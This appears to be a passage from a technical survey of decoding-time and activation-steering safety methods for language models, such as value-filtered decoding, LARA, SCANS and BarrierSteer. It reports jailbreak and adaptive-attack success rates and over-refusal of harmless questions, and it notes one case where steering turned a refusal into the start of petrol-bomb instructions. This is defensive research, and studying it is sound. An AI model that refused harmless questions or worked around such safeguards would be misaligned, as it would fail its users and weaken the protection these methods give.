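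Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same answers in six languages. Most judges were fairly consistent about the safety of answers to violent requests, but much less so about advice in regulated fields such as finance. The study measured consistency across languages rather than agreement with people, but if a judge's verdict on the same answer changes with the language, at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

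A judge that matches human labels in one experiment may not match them in the next. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's answers become less reliable on other models and defences. The gap between automated scores and human ratings has narrowed for overt abuse, but these studies don't repeat the most useful part of the 2021 experiment, which compared the two as the intervention got stronger.

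### Which methods these weaknesses affect

Biased labels affect both trained and training-free methods. GeDi, DExperts, RAD and SASA learned from Jigsaw's comments, LLMSafeGuard stores some of them, and TIDE calls a classifier that Jigsaw trained. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective scored 27.9 percent of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4 percent in White-aligned English. Since TIDE keeps searching until the score is below 0.5, it would probably alter text in African American English more often.

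Self-debiasing uses no toxicity labels, but Xu and colleagues expected prompt-based methods to show similar bias. Filtering the steered model's training data could also weaken self-debiasing and SASA, because both rely on that model's own knowledge of toxicity. When Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on the activations of their most strictly filtered model, the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

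Trained control models are harder to correct. GeDi and DExperts apply their bias at every token, even in harmless text, and removing it requires better labels and retraining. With LLMSafeGuard, an operator can delete a badly labelled example, and with TIDE they can switch to another scorer.

Errors in the scorer affect TIDE more than RAD, because TIDE changes its text to lower the same score it is judged by. If RAD writes a harmless sentence about a gay man and Perspective flags it, the sentence counts as a failure. TIDE would keep changing the sentence until Perspective stopped flagging it, so some of its advantage in the toxic rate may come from removing harmless text. Changing the scorer also changes what TIDE writes, but it doesn't affect a reward model that has already been trained.

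The faults of perplexity depend on how a method picks its tokens, not on whether the method is trained. Human ratings would avoid these faults, but even recent work often includes few of them. For *CausalDetox* (2026), which steers a model's activations, two authors rated the outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced each one.

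## Value-filtered decoding: a trained probe that limits unnecessary intervention

Most of the tests so far asked a model to continue a sentence, often one chosen to provoke abuse, but chat models usually answer questions safely without steering. In the main experiment below, between 76 and 86 percent of the unsteered answers were harmless, even though the questions came from safety research. A method that adjusts every token therefore mostly changes answers that needed no correction, and may make them less helpful.

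Value-filtered decoding keeps the model's own next token unless a probe predicts that the answer will probably end up unsafe. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues presented it in May 2026 in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. An operator can limit how often the method intervenes in an answer that would have been safe.

### The value of an unfinished answer

Let r be 1 if a finished answer is safe and 0 if it isn't. The value function gives the probability of a safe ending, given the prompt x and the tokens written so far, if the unsteered model writes the rest:

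V(x, y_1…y_t) = P(r = 1 | x, y_1…y_t)

Before the first token, V is p, the probability that the prompt gets a safe answer. After that, the current value is the average of the possible values one token later, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If the next token leads to a value of 0.98 with probability 0.8 and to 0.58 with probability 0.2, the current value is 0.90.

A reward model trained on finished answers may score a partial answer well even when its value is low. For example, an answer to a dangerous question that opens with "Sure, here is how" contains nothing harmful yet, but it is likely to become harmful as it continues.

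### ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS

*ARGS* (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses such a reward model anyway. It scores the k most likely next tokens much as RAD does, adding the reward, multiplied by a weight w, to the language model's score. The simplest version picks the token with the highest total.

On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, LLaMA-7B earned an average reward 19.6 percent higher with ARGS than with greedy decoding, but the same reward model both steered the text and graded it. GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer at least as good as the greedy one in 64 percent of comparisons. Against ordinary top-k sampling, the figure was only 54 percent, including ties, so ARGS lost the other 46 percent and had little or no advantage.

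In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a separate model to estimate the value itself. They train this scorer either on the steered model's finished answers, like CriticControl's critic, or with the averaging rule above. With the averaging rule, the scorer learns to make its estimate for a fragment match the average of its estimates one token later.

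Controlled decoding then multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), the same reweighting as in RAD and SASA. Doing this token by token hardly improved helpfulness and harmlessness. Sampling several blocks of up to 32 tokens and keeping the one with the highest value worked much better, although choosing the best of several whole answers worked better still.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARDS, which also works with longer pieces. CARDS ends a segment wherever the model's uncertainty about the next token becomes high, which often marks the start of a new phrase. An ordinary reward model then scores all the text up to that point. If the score reaches a target, which rises as the answer gets longer, CARDS keeps the segment. Otherwise it usually discards the segment and samples another.

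This saves a lot of time. Writing 100 answers with LLaMA-7B took 76 minutes, compared with 239 for ARGS and 235 for choosing the best of 20 answers. But the effect on safety was small. The success rate of harmful requests from AdvBench fell from 100 to 93 percent for LLaMA-7B and from 71 to 63 percent for Mistral-7B.

### A threshold instead of a weight

Value-filtered decoding uses the value only to decide whether a token is acceptable:

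1. The steered model draws a next token in the usual way.
2. The probe estimates the value of the text with that token appended. If the estimate is at least c, the token stays.
3. Otherwise the model draws 39 more candidates, and the method takes the first one that reaches c.
4. If none does, the method takes the candidate with the highest value.

Apart from the last step, this amounts to removing every token with a value below c and rescaling the rest. The acceptable tokens keep their relative probabilities, whereas reweighting changes them all. Here is an example with three candidates and c = 0.3:

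| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Unsteered probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Value filter | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Reweighting, λ = 2 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Reweighting, λ = 10 | 0.84 | 0.16 | below 0.001 |

Weak reweighting leaves the dangerous token with a 3 percent chance of being sampled. Strong reweighting removes the token, but also halves the probability of token B, which was nearly as safe as token A.

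With exact values and unlimited draws, the filter would make every answer safe, provided the prompt's value is at least c. A finished answer has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, and the filter would never accept a token that brings the value to 0. Another token would always be acceptable, because the averaging rule means that at least one next token has a value no lower than the current one. In practice, unsafe answers get through mainly because the probe makes mistakes.

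The probe is a three-layer network that takes the steered model's hidden states as input. For Mistral-7B it has about 34 million parameters, half a percent of the model's total. To train it on HH-RLHF, Einbinder and colleagues had the steered model generate 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Llama-3.1-8B labelled each of the 120,000 answers safe or unsafe, and the probe learned to predict that label from every token. For the other two datasets, they used 16 answers per prompt.

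### How often the filter disturbs a safe answer

Suppose that the values are exact, every prompt has a 0.9 chance of a safe answer, and c is 0.3. Out of 1,000 unsteered answers, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. The value of every unsafe answer must fall below 0.3, because it ends at 0. Some safe answers also dip below 0.3 before recovering. When an answer first drops below 0.3, its chance of ending safely is less than 3 in 10, so fewer than three of these answers end safely for every seven that don't. With 100 unsafe answers, at most 43 safe ones, or 4.8 percent of the 900, can have dipped below the threshold.

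In general, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

c / (1 − c) · average of (1 − p) / p

where the average is over safe answers. For the example, this gives 0.429 × 0.111, or 4.8 percent again.

The average in the formula equals the overall ratio of unsafe to safe answers. Prompts with a low p have a large (1 − p)/p, but they also contribute few safe answers, and the two effects cancel. For HH-RLHF, about 86 percent of the unsteered answers in a held-out sample were safe, so the limit at c = 0.3 would be 7 percent.

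Einbinder and colleagues prove the bound with a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. They track the odds that an answer will end unsafely, divided by those odds at the start. Among answers that do end safely, this ratio starts at 1 and, on average, neither rises nor falls from one token to the next. By Ville's inequality, a fair game that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a 1 in L chance of ever reaching L. In the example, the odds of an unsafe ending start at 1 to 9 and must rise 21-fold, to 7 to 3, before the filter acts, so an answer that would end safely has at most a 1 in 21 chance of triggering it.

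The argument fails if an estimated value of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30 percent chance of safety. On the three datasets, the probe's estimates were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. The training method probably contributes to this error, because it gives unsafe examples more than twice the weight of safe ones so that they have enough influence on the probe. That weighting alone would turn a true value of 0.9 into an estimate of about 0.79.

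Calibration restores a limit on unnecessary intervention even if the probe's values are inaccurate. Einbinder and colleagues took 1,000 held-out answers from the unsteered model, kept the safe ones, and recorded the probe's lowest value in each. They then chose the highest c that disturbs no more than a chosen share, α, of these answers, with a small allowance for sampling error. With 860 safe answers and α = 0.05, at most 42 may have a lowest value below c.

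The guarantee then holds for any probe, on average over new safe answers of the same kind as those used for calibration. With a bad probe, the threshold is low and the filter catches few unsafe answers. If users start asking about new subjects, or attackers write prompts unlike those in the calibration set, the filter may disturb more safe answers than the limit allows.

### What the limit costs in safety

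The experiments used three steered models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 E4B) and three sets of prompts (HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF). These are the results for HH-RLHF at different limits, with Llama-3.1-8B judging the answers. Without steering, 84 percent of the answers were harmless.

| Limit α | Harmless | Helpful | Answers left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
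| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

If the filter may disturb at most 5 percent of the answers that were already safe, safety does not improve. Reaching 93.5 percent safety requires raising that limit to 45 percent. With exact values instead of the probe's estimates, a limit of 7 percent would have made nearly every answer safe, so the quality of the probe matters far more than the choice between a threshold and a weight. On BeaverTails, the share of harmless answers rose from 86 percent without steering to 86.5 percent at α = 0.05 and 90 percent at α = 0.45.

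The filter seems to fail at 5 percent because it often replaces unsafe answers with other unsafe ones, not because it misses them. Out of every 100 answers, the filter changed about 17. The limit allows only about 4 of these to be safe ones, so around 13 would have been unsafe, out of roughly 15 unsafe answers. These are rough estimates from a few hundred prompts. A plausible explanation is that, with a low threshold, the filter intervenes only once an answer is very likely to end badly, and then accepts any token that is slightly better.

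A small change by the filter can be enough to prevent a harmful answer. Asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town, Mistral-7B wrote that tampering with them is illegal without "permission", and then gave instructions. With the filter, it wrote "authorization" instead and advised against trying. But the filter can also make a safe answer dangerous. In another example, the unsteered model declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb. The filter rejected a word in the middle of this refusal, and the new version continued "for educational purposes" and began describing one.

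The judge counted any refusal of a harmful request as unhelpful, so the fall in helpfulness is less worrying than it looks. Among safe answers, Einbinder and colleagues found no significant loss of helpfulness. They didn't separately test harmless questions that sound suspicious, which would have measured over-refusal better.

Generation also slows as the filter intervenes more. From the mildest setting to the strongest, speed fell 35 percent on HH-RLHF and 23 percent on BeaverTails. The competing methods ran at similar speeds.

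### The comparison with other methods

Einbinder and colleagues gave ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS the same probe that the filter uses, and ran all of them token by token. This isolates the effect of the decoding rule, but it leaves out the blocks in controlled decoding and the segments in CARDS, which made those two methods work well.

Their version of ARGS may also be weaker than usual. They describe adding the value to a token's probability, whereas *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes ARGS as adding the reward to the logits. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, their logits differ by 6.2. Values run from 0 to 1, so with w = 2, adding them to the logits can narrow that gap by at most 2. Adding them to the probabilities lets the very unlikely token win if its value is higher by just 0.25.

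The clearest numbers come from a test of how well the filter and controlled decoding cope with errors in the probe. Before adding any errors, the shares of harmless answers were:

| Dataset | Unsteered | Controlled decoding, λ = 0.2 | Value filter | Filter's limit α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 0.45 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.795 | 0.935 | 0.85 |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.885 | 0.925 | 0.65 |

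Only the difference on PKU-SafeRLHF is clearly larger than chance would explain, and there the filter was allowed to disturb up to 85 percent of safe answers. Einbinder and colleagues advise against a limit that high. They ran controlled decoding at the mildest setting they tried, which can change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by a factor of at most 1.22. They chose these settings to match an assumption in one of their proofs, not to give each method its best result.

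They then added random errors to the probe's estimates. With errors twice as large as the normal variation in the estimates, the filter still did better than controlled decoding on all three datasets, with 0.945 against 0.890, 0.875 against 0.795, and 0.895 against 0.870. In their theory, reweighting amplifies errors because the value appears in an exponent. But there is little to amplify at λ = 0.2, so the test provides almost no evidence about controlled decoding at the stronger settings where the problem should appear.

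The filter's answers were also much closer in meaning to the unsteered ones, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The other methods changed every answer. Part of this advantage probably comes from how the methods draw tokens. The filter keeps the model's first draw if it passes, so most of the text can be identical. Reweighting draws again from slightly different probabilities, which can produce a different answer even if the model was about equally likely to give either one. A user who sees only one answer wouldn't notice. Mudgal and colleagues instead measured the KL divergence from the unsteered model, which avoids this problem.

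### One model as teacher and judge

The method needs a trained classifier and held-out safe answers, which Einbinder and colleagues list as limitations. They suggest that model providers could publish ready-made value classifiers so that operators wouldn't have to train their own.

A further weakness is that the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled the training data, selected the safe answers for calibration and judged the results. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the same circularity in research with Perspective API. The competing methods used the same probe, so the problem affects them too and casts more doubt on the absolute figures than on the ranking. Under the judge's instructions, any answer containing a slur also counts as unsafe, even if it quotes the word to explain why it is offensive.

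Einbinder and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with their own on 280 answers and agreed with it on 91.4 percent. They had adjusted its instructions to improve agreement, so this figure may be somewhat high. The judge's 8.6 percent error rate on that sample is higher than the 6.5 percent of HH-RLHF answers it still called unsafe after filtering. As in the experiments by Welbl and colleagues, the remaining differences between strong settings may reflect the judge more than the methods.

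### Putting a price on harm

A method from July 2026 limits harm directly instead of limiting interference. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, train one model to score how helpful an answer is, r, and another to score how harmful it is, h. Their method, LARA, ranks answers by

r − λ · h

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets how many units of helpfulness are needed to offset one unit of harm. Suppose one answer has r = 3 and h = 1, and a safer one has r = 2 and h = −2. With λ = 0, the first answer scores higher. With λ = 0.6, the value that Chittepu and colleagues found for Llama-3.2-3B, the safer answer scores higher, at 3.2 against 2.4.

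The operator sets a limit on average harm instead of guessing λ. Raising λ never increases average harm, so a binary search can find the lowest λ that meets the limit. To calibrate λ, Chittepu and colleagues had the steered model write 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts. They repeated the search on 10,000 resampled versions of the data, which took about two minutes, and chose a λ near the top of the resulting range to be cautious. Generating the 40,000 answers and training the two scoring models takes much longer.

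In its best-performing form, LARA writes 20 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. This generates about 20 times as much text as the value filter, and the user sees nothing until all 20 answers are finished. LARA also can't return a safe answer if none of the 20 is safe. For Llama-3.2-3B, average harm was −3.50 with no penalty and −4.13 with a penalty weight of 0.6. Reaching −4.52 required a weight of 17.4, and no weight could reach −5.

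On 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, LARA with 20 answers had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't change the model's weights. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which fine-tunes the model with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, did better than all of them.

These results rely on two scoring models from the group that created BeaverTails, the dataset on which Chittepu and colleagues trained their own scorers. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, changing λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini confusing helpfulness with harmlessness, since its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is possible, but a large improvement in safety should still have raised its harmlessness ratings. Human ratings could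 settle the question.

LARA's limit also applies only to the average, so a model can meet it while giving a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones. The mathematical result applies to sampling whole answers. Chittepu and colleagues also used the combined score token by token, but call this a heuristic. In the token-by-token version, ARGS was less helpful than the unsteered model, and controlled decoding did best. They attribute the difference to ARGS's use of a reward model trained on finished answers, which supports the case for learning a value function.

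A value function in a separate model may also be easier to reuse than a probe, because each new steered model needs its own probe, as with SASA's classifier. Mudgal and colleagues trained their scorer for the smallest PaLM 2 model and then used it to steer a larger one without retraining. It still performed about as well as choosing the best of several complete answers.

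## Steering the internal activations of chat models

A steering vector changes the model's activations, whereas value-filtered decoding only reads them and changes which tokens the model chooses. In chat models, steering vectors are usually meant to trigger refusals that the model learned in safety training but that a jailbreak would otherwise prevent.

### Computing a steering vector

The operator runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the activations at the last token of each request in a chosen layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

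v = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

When a new request arrives, the method replaces the activations a in that layer with

a + α · v

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two. If activations average (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference v is (2, 0). With α = 1.5, adding αv moves a request's activation from (1.2, 0.8) to (4.2, 0.8). The model then processes the request more like a harmful one and is more likely to refuse.

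Finding a steering vector takes labelled examples but no gradient training, and adding it takes almost no computation. But the vector also changes how the model responds to harmless requests. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for these methods, didn't test steering towards refusal because earlier work had shown that it makes a model refuse everything. A useful method therefore needs a way to select which requests to steer.

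### How SCANS chooses a direction

*SCANS* (Safety-Conscious Activation Steering; Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) adds the vector when a request looks harmful and subtracts it when a request looks harmless. It computes the vector from 64 harmful requests in AdvBench and 64 questions in TruthfulQA, a set of harmless questions that invite common misconceptions.

SCANS steers layers 10 to 20 of Llama-2-7b-chat, the middle third of the model, because the steering vector makes tokens such as "rejected", "impossible" and "cannot" more likely there. Steering the earlier layers instead raised perplexity from 8 to nearly 3,000.

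SCANS then classifies each request in four steps:

1. It appends an agreeable opening such as "Sure" to the request.
2. It computes the difference between the activations at the end of the request and those after the added word.
3. It takes the cosine similarity between this difference and the average difference for the 64 harmful examples, averaged over the middle and later layers.
4. If the similarity is at least 0.75, it adds the steering vector. Otherwise it subtracts it.

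The idea is that agreeing to a harmful request changes the activations in a characteristic way. The threshold has a large effect, as Cao and colleagues found on XSTest, which mixes unsafe questions with safe ones that use similar words:

| Setting on Llama-2-7b-chat | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.0% | 100% |
| Threshold 0.70 | 33.2% | 99.5% |
| Threshold 0.75 | 9.2% | 93.5% |
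| Threshold 0.80 | 3.6% | 71.0% |

They chose the threshold of 0.75 from results on the test sets, which probably makes SCANS look somewhat better than it would on new requests. They also tuned α separately for each of the two Vicuna models. For the smaller one, they used different values for different test sets, which an operator couldn't do without knowing where a request came from.

SCANS slows Llama-2-7b-chat by only 2 percent, from 40.6 to 39.6 tokens per second. But it lowers accuracy on MMLU from 47.2 to 40.5 percent, a loss of 30 percent of the model's margin over random guessing. That drop is hard to reconcile with the abstract's description of capability as "almost unchanged", although the description is fair for the 13-billion-parameter version, which loses only 0.6 points. A likely cause is that SCANS steers every prompt, so it pushes even ordinary exam questions away from refusal,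 at α = 3.5, in 11 layers.

### The survey's test on Llama-2-7b-chat

In their 2025 survey, Pan and colleagues compared SCANS with three methods that intervene in other ways:

- SafeDecoding fine-tunes an expert version of the model on safe answers and combines its next-token probabilities with those of the original.
- URIAL places a system prompt and three worked examples before the question.
- RA-LLM randomly drops parts of the request and checks whether the model still accepts it, since a jailbreak often depends on its exact wording.

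The evaluation used 456 harmful requests from AdvBench, 500 jailbreaks from SafeEdit and 753 harmless questions from TruthfulQA. A safety classifier judged the answers to the harmful requests, and a keyword search counted refusals of the harmless questions.

| Method | AdvBench, safe answers | SafeEdit, safe answers | TruthfulQA, harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 99.78% | 37.60% | 5.05% |
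| SafeDecoding | 100% | 94.60% | 54.44% |
| URIAL | 99.34% | 66.60% | 15.94% |
| SCANS | 99.34% | 97.80% | 0.80% |
| RA-LLM | 100% | 98.00% | 36.12% |

The AdvBench results don't show which method is safest, because the unmodified model already handles all but one of the requests safely. On SafeEdit, SCANS and RA-LLM differ by one question out of 500, but RA-LLM refuses more than a third of the harmless questions. SCANS therefore has the best balance between safety and answering harmless questions in this test, by a wide margin.

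The TruthfulQA results overstate how well SCANS avoids refusing harmless prompts. Its steering vector was built from examples in AdvBench and TruthfulQA, then tested on the remaining TruthfulQA questions, so it only had to separate two datasets it was built to separate. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a different set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, Cao and colleagues report that Llama-2-7b-chat with SCANS still refused 60 percent, down from 91 percent without steering but far above the 0.8 percent on TruthfulQA.

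The SafeEdit result is better evidence because SCANS took no examples from that dataset. But the scores come from the SafeEdit classifier, which is unreliable, according to the DSCD paper, because it reacts to particular tokens.

Pan and colleagues present the table as a comparison between training-free methods and fine-tuning. SafeDecoding is the only trained baseline, and it is an odd choice to represent fine-tuning because it keeps the original model and adds an expert at decoding time. By their own definition, it is a training-free method, like GenARM. The experiment therefore doesn't compare SCANS with a model whose weights were fine-tuned for the task.

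They also treat refusals on TruthfulQA as a partial sign of damage to the model's knowledge, and conclude that fine-tuning does the most damage. But refusals are an unreliable sign of such damage, because SCANS refuses almost no harmless questions and still answers fewer MMLU exam questions correctly.

Finally, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only one model, Llama-2-7b-chat, from 2023. This model refuses unusually often, so a method that corrects over-refusal has more room for improvement there than on other models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SCANS reduced refusals of XSTest's safe questions from 13.6 to 4.0 percent.

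### How the examples change the vector

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (*Genesis Steering*, 2026) tested how much the choice of examples matters. They computed vectors from seven safety datasets for each of two models, using 128 requests paired with refusals and 128 paired with helpful answers. They scored each vector by the share of responses it could switch between refusing and answering at some strength, averaged over both directions of the switch.

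| Source of the examples | In Tülu-3's training data? | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, held-out part | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

They expected examples from a model's own fine-tuning data to work best. These do score 0.066 higher on average on Tülu-3-8B, but the same datasets have a larger advantage, 0.091, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't known to have been trained on any of them. Much of the difference also comes from one weak dataset. Without Do-Not-Answer, the advantage shrinks to 0.012 on Tülu and 0.039 on Llama. In the most direct comparison, on CoCoNot, the held-out examples do as well as those used in training.

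The datasets rank in nearly the same order on both models, so a good set of examples may be worth reusing. This is weak evidence of transfer, because both models come from the same base model and Bodin and colleagues computed a new vector for each. They didn't test whether a vector computed for one model works on another.

They tried choosing examples by how familiar each one was to the model. With one measure of familiarity, the score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell to 0.489, compared with 0.943 for randomly chosen examples. The chosen refusals and answers came from the datasets in different proportions, so the vector partly captured differences between the datasets.

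SCANS takes all its harmful examples from AdvBench and all its harmless ones from TruthfulQA, so it may have the same problem. AdvBench consists largely of commands and TruthfulQA of questions, and the vector may partly reflect that difference. It must also capture something about harm, since SCANS works on XSTest, where safe and unsafe questions look alike.

### Twenty vectors for reasoning models

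Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and these steps can contain dangerous details even when the answer is a refusal. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) steers such models with 20 vectors, each for a different safety principle, such as privacy or preventing physical harm.

For each principle, they average the activations for prompts that led to safe outputs and for prompts that led to unsafe ones. The vector points from the unsafe average to the safe one and has a length of 1. For a new prompt with activations h, the method computes

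distance from h to the safe average − distance from h to the unsafe average

and adds the vector only if the result exceeds a set margin. A prompt that raises a privacy problem but no other can therefore activate one vector and leave the other 19 unused. SCANS, by contrast, pushes every prompt one way or the other.

Li and colleagues tested three models on about 2,000 prompts from the sources of their examples and about 2,000 from new sources. Two language models judged the outputs against all 20 principles. The table shows the number of unsafe outputs before and after steering.

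| Model | Prompts | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | Same sources | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
| | New sources | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Same sources | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
| | New sources | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Same sources | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |
| | New sources | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, the overall unsafe count fell by an average of 40.8 percent, and final answers alone improved slightly more, by 43.6 and 44.9 percent. The model kept 97.7 percent of its average accuracy on three tests of general ability. MiMo-7B lost more accuracy, and the smallest model lost more on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

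The vectors evidently also work on prompts from new sources. But about 17 percent of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's final answers to those prompts were still unsafe, so the method wouldn't be enough by itself. The evaluation also doesn't measure over-refusal.

In a smaller experiment, steering with selected vectors lowered the unsafe rate more than steering with all 20 vectors on every prompt. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 60 to 15 percent with selection and to 55 percent without it. The larger model's rate fell from 80 to 40 percent with selection and to 55 percent without it. All these rates are multiples of 5 percent, which suggests that the experiment used only about 20 prompts, so the exact size of each reduction is uncertain.

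Raising the steering strength α from 2.0 to 2.5 undid part of the improvement. When Li and colleagues kept adding the vectors over a longer stretch of text, the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes wrote gibberish that the judges scored as safe.

### BarrierSteer: learning where the safe region ends

Steering with a fixed vector moves every activation in the same direction. BarrierSteer, a trained method from *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), instead computes a separate correction for each token. It does this using a small neural network trained to judge whether the current activations are safe.

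The network computes a number b from the activations in layer 20. It is positive in the safe region and negative outside it. The method borrows its rule from control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep robots within safe limits. Let d be the change in activations since the previous token, and g the direction in which b rises fastest (its gradient). If b is negative, the method replaces d with

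d + g · max(0, −(g · d + α · b)) / ‖g‖²

This correction is the smallest change that makes b rise by at least α times its distance below zero, if b is roughly linear nearby. For example, suppose b is −2, α is 0.01 and the latest step lowered b by 1. Overall, b must rise by at least 0.02, so the correction has to add 1.02. With α this low, the method mostly cancels the step towards unsafe text and does little to push the activations back to safety.

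Tran and colleagues trained the network on answers to 320 harmful requests under nine kinds of attack, then tested it on 80 other requests. They also tested it against an adaptive attack, which searches for weaknesses in the defended model and was not used in training. Self-Reminder, one of the methods they compared it with, only places safety reminders before and after the user's prompt.

| Steered model | Method | Success of nine known attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Arithmetic problems solved (GSM8K) |
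|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 19.5% | 70.0% | 28.0% | 74.2% |
| | Self-Reminder | 12.9% | 66.0% | 38.8% | 72.8% |
| | BarrierSteer | 0% | 53.0% | 32.0% | 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | None | 51.2% | 74.0% | 20.4% | 64.2% |
| | Self-Reminder | 20.3% | 74.0% | 22.0% | 67.6% |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.8% | 19.6% | 21.0% | 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 6.1% | 72.0% | 41.6% | 20.9% |
| | Self-Reminder | 3.2% | 2.0% | 68.0% | 9.6% |
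| | BarrierSteer | 1.3% | 1.6% | 43.4% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | None | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 24.9% |
| | Self-Reminder | 9.1% | 40.0% | 36.4% | 31.0% |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 13.0% |

BarrierSteer blocks nearly all the attacks it was trained on without causing much more over-refusal. Its protection against the adaptive attack is uneven, and more than half of those attacks still succeeded on Gemma-2-9B. MMLU scores hardly changed, except for a 1.7-point loss on Ministral-8B. On Llama-2-7B, BarrierSteer lost no points while SCANS lost 6.7, perhaps because BarrierSteer doesn't change activations that already look safe.

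Qwen2-1.5B solved only about half as many arithmetic problems with BarrierSteer as without it, so the claim that the method preserves ability doesn't hold for every model. Steering strength doesn't seem to be the cause, because a setting ten times weaker gave the same result. Three other methods that alter activations also scored between 12 and 13 percent, so something in the shared test software could be responsible.

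Strengthening the correction by raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 roughly halved the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen2-1.5B, to 12.7 percent. However, the model also refused 60 percent of harmless questions, and its MMLU score fell from 55.7 to 50.2 percent.

Correcting a token adds only 2.4 milliseconds on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP, an earlier method that searches for each correction by gradient descent. For scale, Llama-2-7b-chat took about 25 milliseconds per token in the SCANS speed test.

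Tran and colleagues trained 14 neural networks, one for each category of risk, and combined them with a formula that closely approximates the lowest of their values. This cut the share of harmful answers from Qwen2-1.5B from 22.8 to 0.9 percent. Using one network at a time left an average of 4.7 percent. Combining linear classifiers instead left 2.9 percent, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on curved boundaries.

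Simple steering vectors did poorly in the same experiments. Adding a fixed vector left the success rate of known attacks on Ministral-8B at 51.3 percent. It barely helped on Gemma-2-9B (19.0 percent, down from 19.5), and on Llama-2-7B the attacks succeeded slightly more often (6.5 percent, up from 6.1). Using the trained network to decide when to add the vector still gave much weaker results than BarrierSteer. SCANS did far better on SafeEdit, but it steers 11 layers instead of one and derives its vector from requests instead of answers, so results for one kind of steering vector are weak evidence about another.

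### Where a simple prompt does better

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering vectors with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The goal was to make Gemma-2 models include a concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

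| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.741 |
| LoRA, another light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained by gradient descent | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Prompting scored much higher than steering with a difference-in-means vector, and its lead grew with model size. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while the vector scored near 0.24 on both. A larger model follows instructions better, which helps prompting but not the vector.

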